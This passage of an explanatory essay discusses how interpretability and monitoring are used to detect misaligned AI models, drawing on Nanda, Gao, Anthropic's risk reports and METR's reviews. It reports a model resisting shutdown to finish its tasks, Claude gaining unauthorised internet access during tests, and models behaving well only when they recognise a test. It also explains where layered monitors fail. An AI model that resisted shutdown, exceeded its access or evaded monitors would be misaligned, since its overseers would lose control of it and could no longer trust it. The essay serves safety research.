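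It is even harder to prove that a model is not misaligned. Nanda thinks interpretability might well show that a model is misaligned, but that failing to show this is only weak evidence that the model is aligned. His one large caveat is that he doesn't feel able to predict what AI systems would find if they did the equivalent of thousands of years of research.

Nanda recommends a set of imperfect safeguards, often compared to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes are in different places. Cheap probes could monitor every conversation and trigger slower checks when they detect something. Researchers could also alter a model's activations to suppress its awareness of being tested, or investigate strange behaviour after it occurs. That July, he told Wiblin that finding deceptive AI even "mediumly reliably" would be incredibly helpful.

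### What to fund first

Google DeepMind's pragmatic programme applies the same outlook to research. Its researchers start with a problem in today's models, try the simplest method, and use more complicated ones only if that fails. For example, Nanda told Wiblin about a confused model that had resisted being shut down. A researcher read the model's written reasoning and found that it was resisting so that it could finish its maths problems first. The resistance disappeared when the team changed the prompt, for instance by adding that another model would take over the task, so they never needed to examine the model's activations.

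Someone who shared this outlook would fund monitoring of models' written reasoning before most work on their internals. Nanda thinks this monitoring offers easier gains but warns that it is fragile, because models sometimes give reasons that aren't their real ones and future models might reason in a form that people can't read. He thinks it is more useful to ask whether a model could do something as difficult as sabotage without writing down any of the steps.

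Leo Gao of OpenAI, who led the work on weight-sparse models, defended the ambitious programme in December 2025. Gao would prioritise finding circuits that are simpler and more faithful to the model, like those in the sparse models. A scheming model and an honest one might behave identically in every test, but Gao argues that understanding their mechanisms would make them much easier to tell apart. Gao also expects real understanding to carry over to future models better than techniques that happen to work on current ones.

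The two sides disagree partly about time. A probe can be useful this year, while sparse models still need far too much compute to replace ordinary ones. The pragmatic programme also gets clearer feedback, because it measures progress on tasks with a known answer. But researchers have no such task for a mechanism nobody has seen, unless they plant a mechanism themselves. The pragmatic programme therefore seems better for reducing risk in the next few models, but only something like the ambitious programme could eventually support a claim to have ruled out dangerous mechanisms.

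### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose a developer has two checks, a set of behavioural tests and an internal audit, and each misses 10% of dangerous mechanisms. If their failures are independent, the audit misses 10% of the mechanisms that got past the tests, so 1% get past both. If the two checks fail on the same mechanisms, the second adds nothing and 10% get past both. More generally, if each check misses a share m, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, the share that gets past both is

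m² + ρ × m(1 − m)

When m is 10%, a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the result, from 1% to 1.9%. A correlation of 0.5 raises it to 5.5%.

Adding more checks doesn't help with a blind spot they all share. Suppose 5% of dangerous mechanisms have triggers that appear in nobody's data, so every check misses them, and the checks fail independently on the other 95%. Two checks that each miss 10% overall will together miss about 5.3%, and ten will still miss about 5%.

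This arithmetic also assumes that either check can flag a conversation on its own. If a fast probe selects the conversations that a slower check examines, the developer catches a dangerous one only when both flag it. The table compares the two arrangements for independent checks that each miss 10% of dangerous cases and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones.

| Arrangement | Dangerous cases missed | Harmless cases flagged |
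|---|---|---|
| Either check can raise the alarm | 1% | 2% |
| The second check examines only what the first flags | 19% | 0.01% |

With a million harmless conversations a day, the first arrangement produces about 20,000 false alarms and the second about 100. The second takes much less work to run, but it misses more harmful conversations than either check would alone.

Anthropic used a two-stage search of this kind in 2026 to look for cases where Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be simulations. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents. According to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this search missed a set of transcripts, and a fourth incident turned up in them in August.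 Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This second search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

The first search seems to have missed the fourth incident because it left transcripts out. If so, a second reader of the same 141,000 transcripts would have missed it too. The larger search avoids much of this problem, but finding all four known incidents is weak evidence of its detection rate. A search that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

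### Whether internal evidence fails differently

A model that recognises behavioural tests can behave well in all of them. Amodei compares such tests to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may reveal something but is obviously unreliable. Internal evidence is valuable if it still works when the model recognises the test. The experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests that it can, since suppressing the model's recognition of being tested sometimes increased misaligned behaviour.

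Examining activations may have a greater advantage over questioning the model in commercial models than in experiments. A reply to Nanda's essay pointed out that companies work hard to make a chatbot's answers sound friendly, while researchers who build models for auditing games take less care. Asking a model about its hidden goals might therefore work in an experiment but fail on a commercial product, whose activations have been under less of this pressure than its answers. The advantage could disappear if developers trained models until internal monitors stopped flagging them. Nanda warns that a capable model might learn to make its computation unreadable to researchers' tools.

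Internal and behavioural checks can also fail for the same reason. In AuditBench, the prompts were probably too generic for the internal tools to detect the models that praised only Anthropic researchers, and a behavioural test on those prompts would have missed the praise too.

Researchers could measure how much the failures overlap by planting a wide variety of mechanisms, running the behavioural tests, and counting how many of the missed mechanisms an internal audit finds. Suppose they plant 200, and the tests and the audit each miss 20. If the audit finds 18 of the 20 that the tests missed, the failures look independent, and both checks miss only 2 of the 200. If the audit finds only 4 of those 20, both checks miss 16. That is 8%, barely better than the 10% that either check misses alone, even though the audit's overall detection rate is 90% in both cases.

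The experiment would have to be large, because the result depends on the few mechanisms that the tests miss. Finding 18 out of 20 is consistent with a true detection rate between about 68% and 99%. The result also depends on which behavioural tests the developer already uses. For example, the autoencoder that helped with one AuditBench model would add much less for a developer who already used text completion.

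### What Anthropic's risk reports rest on

In its first risk report, on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) based its reassurance on the model's general abilities, its goals and values, the company's ability to detect and respond to dangerous behaviour, and factors specific to each route to catastrophe. Anthropic claimed strong reassurance about harm that would require the model to take a long series of reliable actions and evade detection, but less about harm from one-off actions. Sabotage with a rare trigger could be a one-off action, since one well-placed security flaw might be enough.

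In its next full report, in February 2026, Anthropic gave only about a page to "exploratory interpretability investigations", alongside sections on the model's written reasoning and on exercises with deliberately misaligned models.

Two months later, Anthropic came close to claiming that it had ruled out dangerous mechanisms in a model. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, as quoted by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, concluded that the model "does not possess any unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk". Redwood notes that this conclusion depends on how reliable the assessment was. The update argues that the assessment would probably have detected coherent misalignment. Redwood also argues that such assessments aren't critical yet, because models at this level seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway.

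Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, was more cautious. It covered Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the company raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

The August report defines misalignment as a property of a computation, whether or not anyone can observe it. A computation is misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would object, for instance because it was unethical or illegal. In the definition, this person has "powerful interpretability tools that may not currently exist". Without such tools, Anthropic has to infer most of its claims about these computations from behaviour.

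Anthropic divides the risk into three parts: known misalignment, unknown misalignment that appears across a broad range of inputs (pervasive), and unknown misalignment that appears only under conditions narrow enough for training and testing to miss (context-dependent). A rare dangerous mechanism belongs in the third part. For each part, the risk is the probability that the misalignment exists, multiplied by the harm it would do and by the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that this formula is true by definition and useful only if someone can measure the factors. If each of the three estimates is a third of the true value, the calculated risk is 1/27 of the true risk.

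The report spends about twelve pages arguing that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, but only about two arguing that the expected harm from unknown context-dependent misalignment is low. Many of the arguments apply to both, but they are weaker for context-dependent misalignment. For example, experience with earlier models is good evidence against a fault that would have appeared in thousands of conversations, but not against one triggered by a single customer's name. Anthropic therefore also argues that a model would have to do many things right to cause a catastrophe, and that current models aren't capable enough. It lists as a limitation that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

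The argument depends heavily on the claim that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine oversight. The evidence is that the models did badly in evaluations of skills such as disguising their actions and reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

A model that knew it was being tested could have hidden these skills. Mowshowitz finds some reassurance in evidence from natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in sentences. This may be the most important use of internal evidence in the report, because much else depends on the behavioural results it supports. But the report's eight main claims do not include the claim that researchers have searched the model's internals and found no dangerous mechanism.

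Anthropic also argues that a model trying to do serious harm would probably make several attempts, and that monitoring would catch at least one. If monitoring has an independent 50% chance of catching each attempt, the chance of catching at least one of five is about 97%. The chance is only 50% if the model tries once, and zero if every attempt happens where nobody is monitoring. Mowshowitz is sceptical because Anthropic found the unauthorised access that happened during its cybersecurity tests only after events at OpenAI prompted a retrospective search.

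### METR's reviews

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the August report's misalignment argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tended to agree that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

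The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not examine the models' activations themselves. If Anthropic's tests missed a mechanism, the report would contain no sign of it, so the reviewers' agreement is not an independent check on the models. Their main reason for agreeing also didn't depend on the evidence about the models' internals. Their criticism of that evidence is therefore more informative than their agreement with the conclusion.

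A model's limited capability is a strong argument for its safety because it covers even mechanisms that nobody has found. If a model can't carry out a catastrophic plan, it doesn't matter what might trigger the attempt. But developers have to make the argument again for each more capable model, and at some point it will fail. It is also weaker for harm that takes little skill, such as inserting a single flaw into important code.

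METR had much more access for a second review, which covered the risk that AI automates AI research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for research ability. Although a model could be good at research without being good at evading oversight, a safety argument based on limited capability needs evidence about both, since a model that does more of a company's research has more opportunities to sabotage it.
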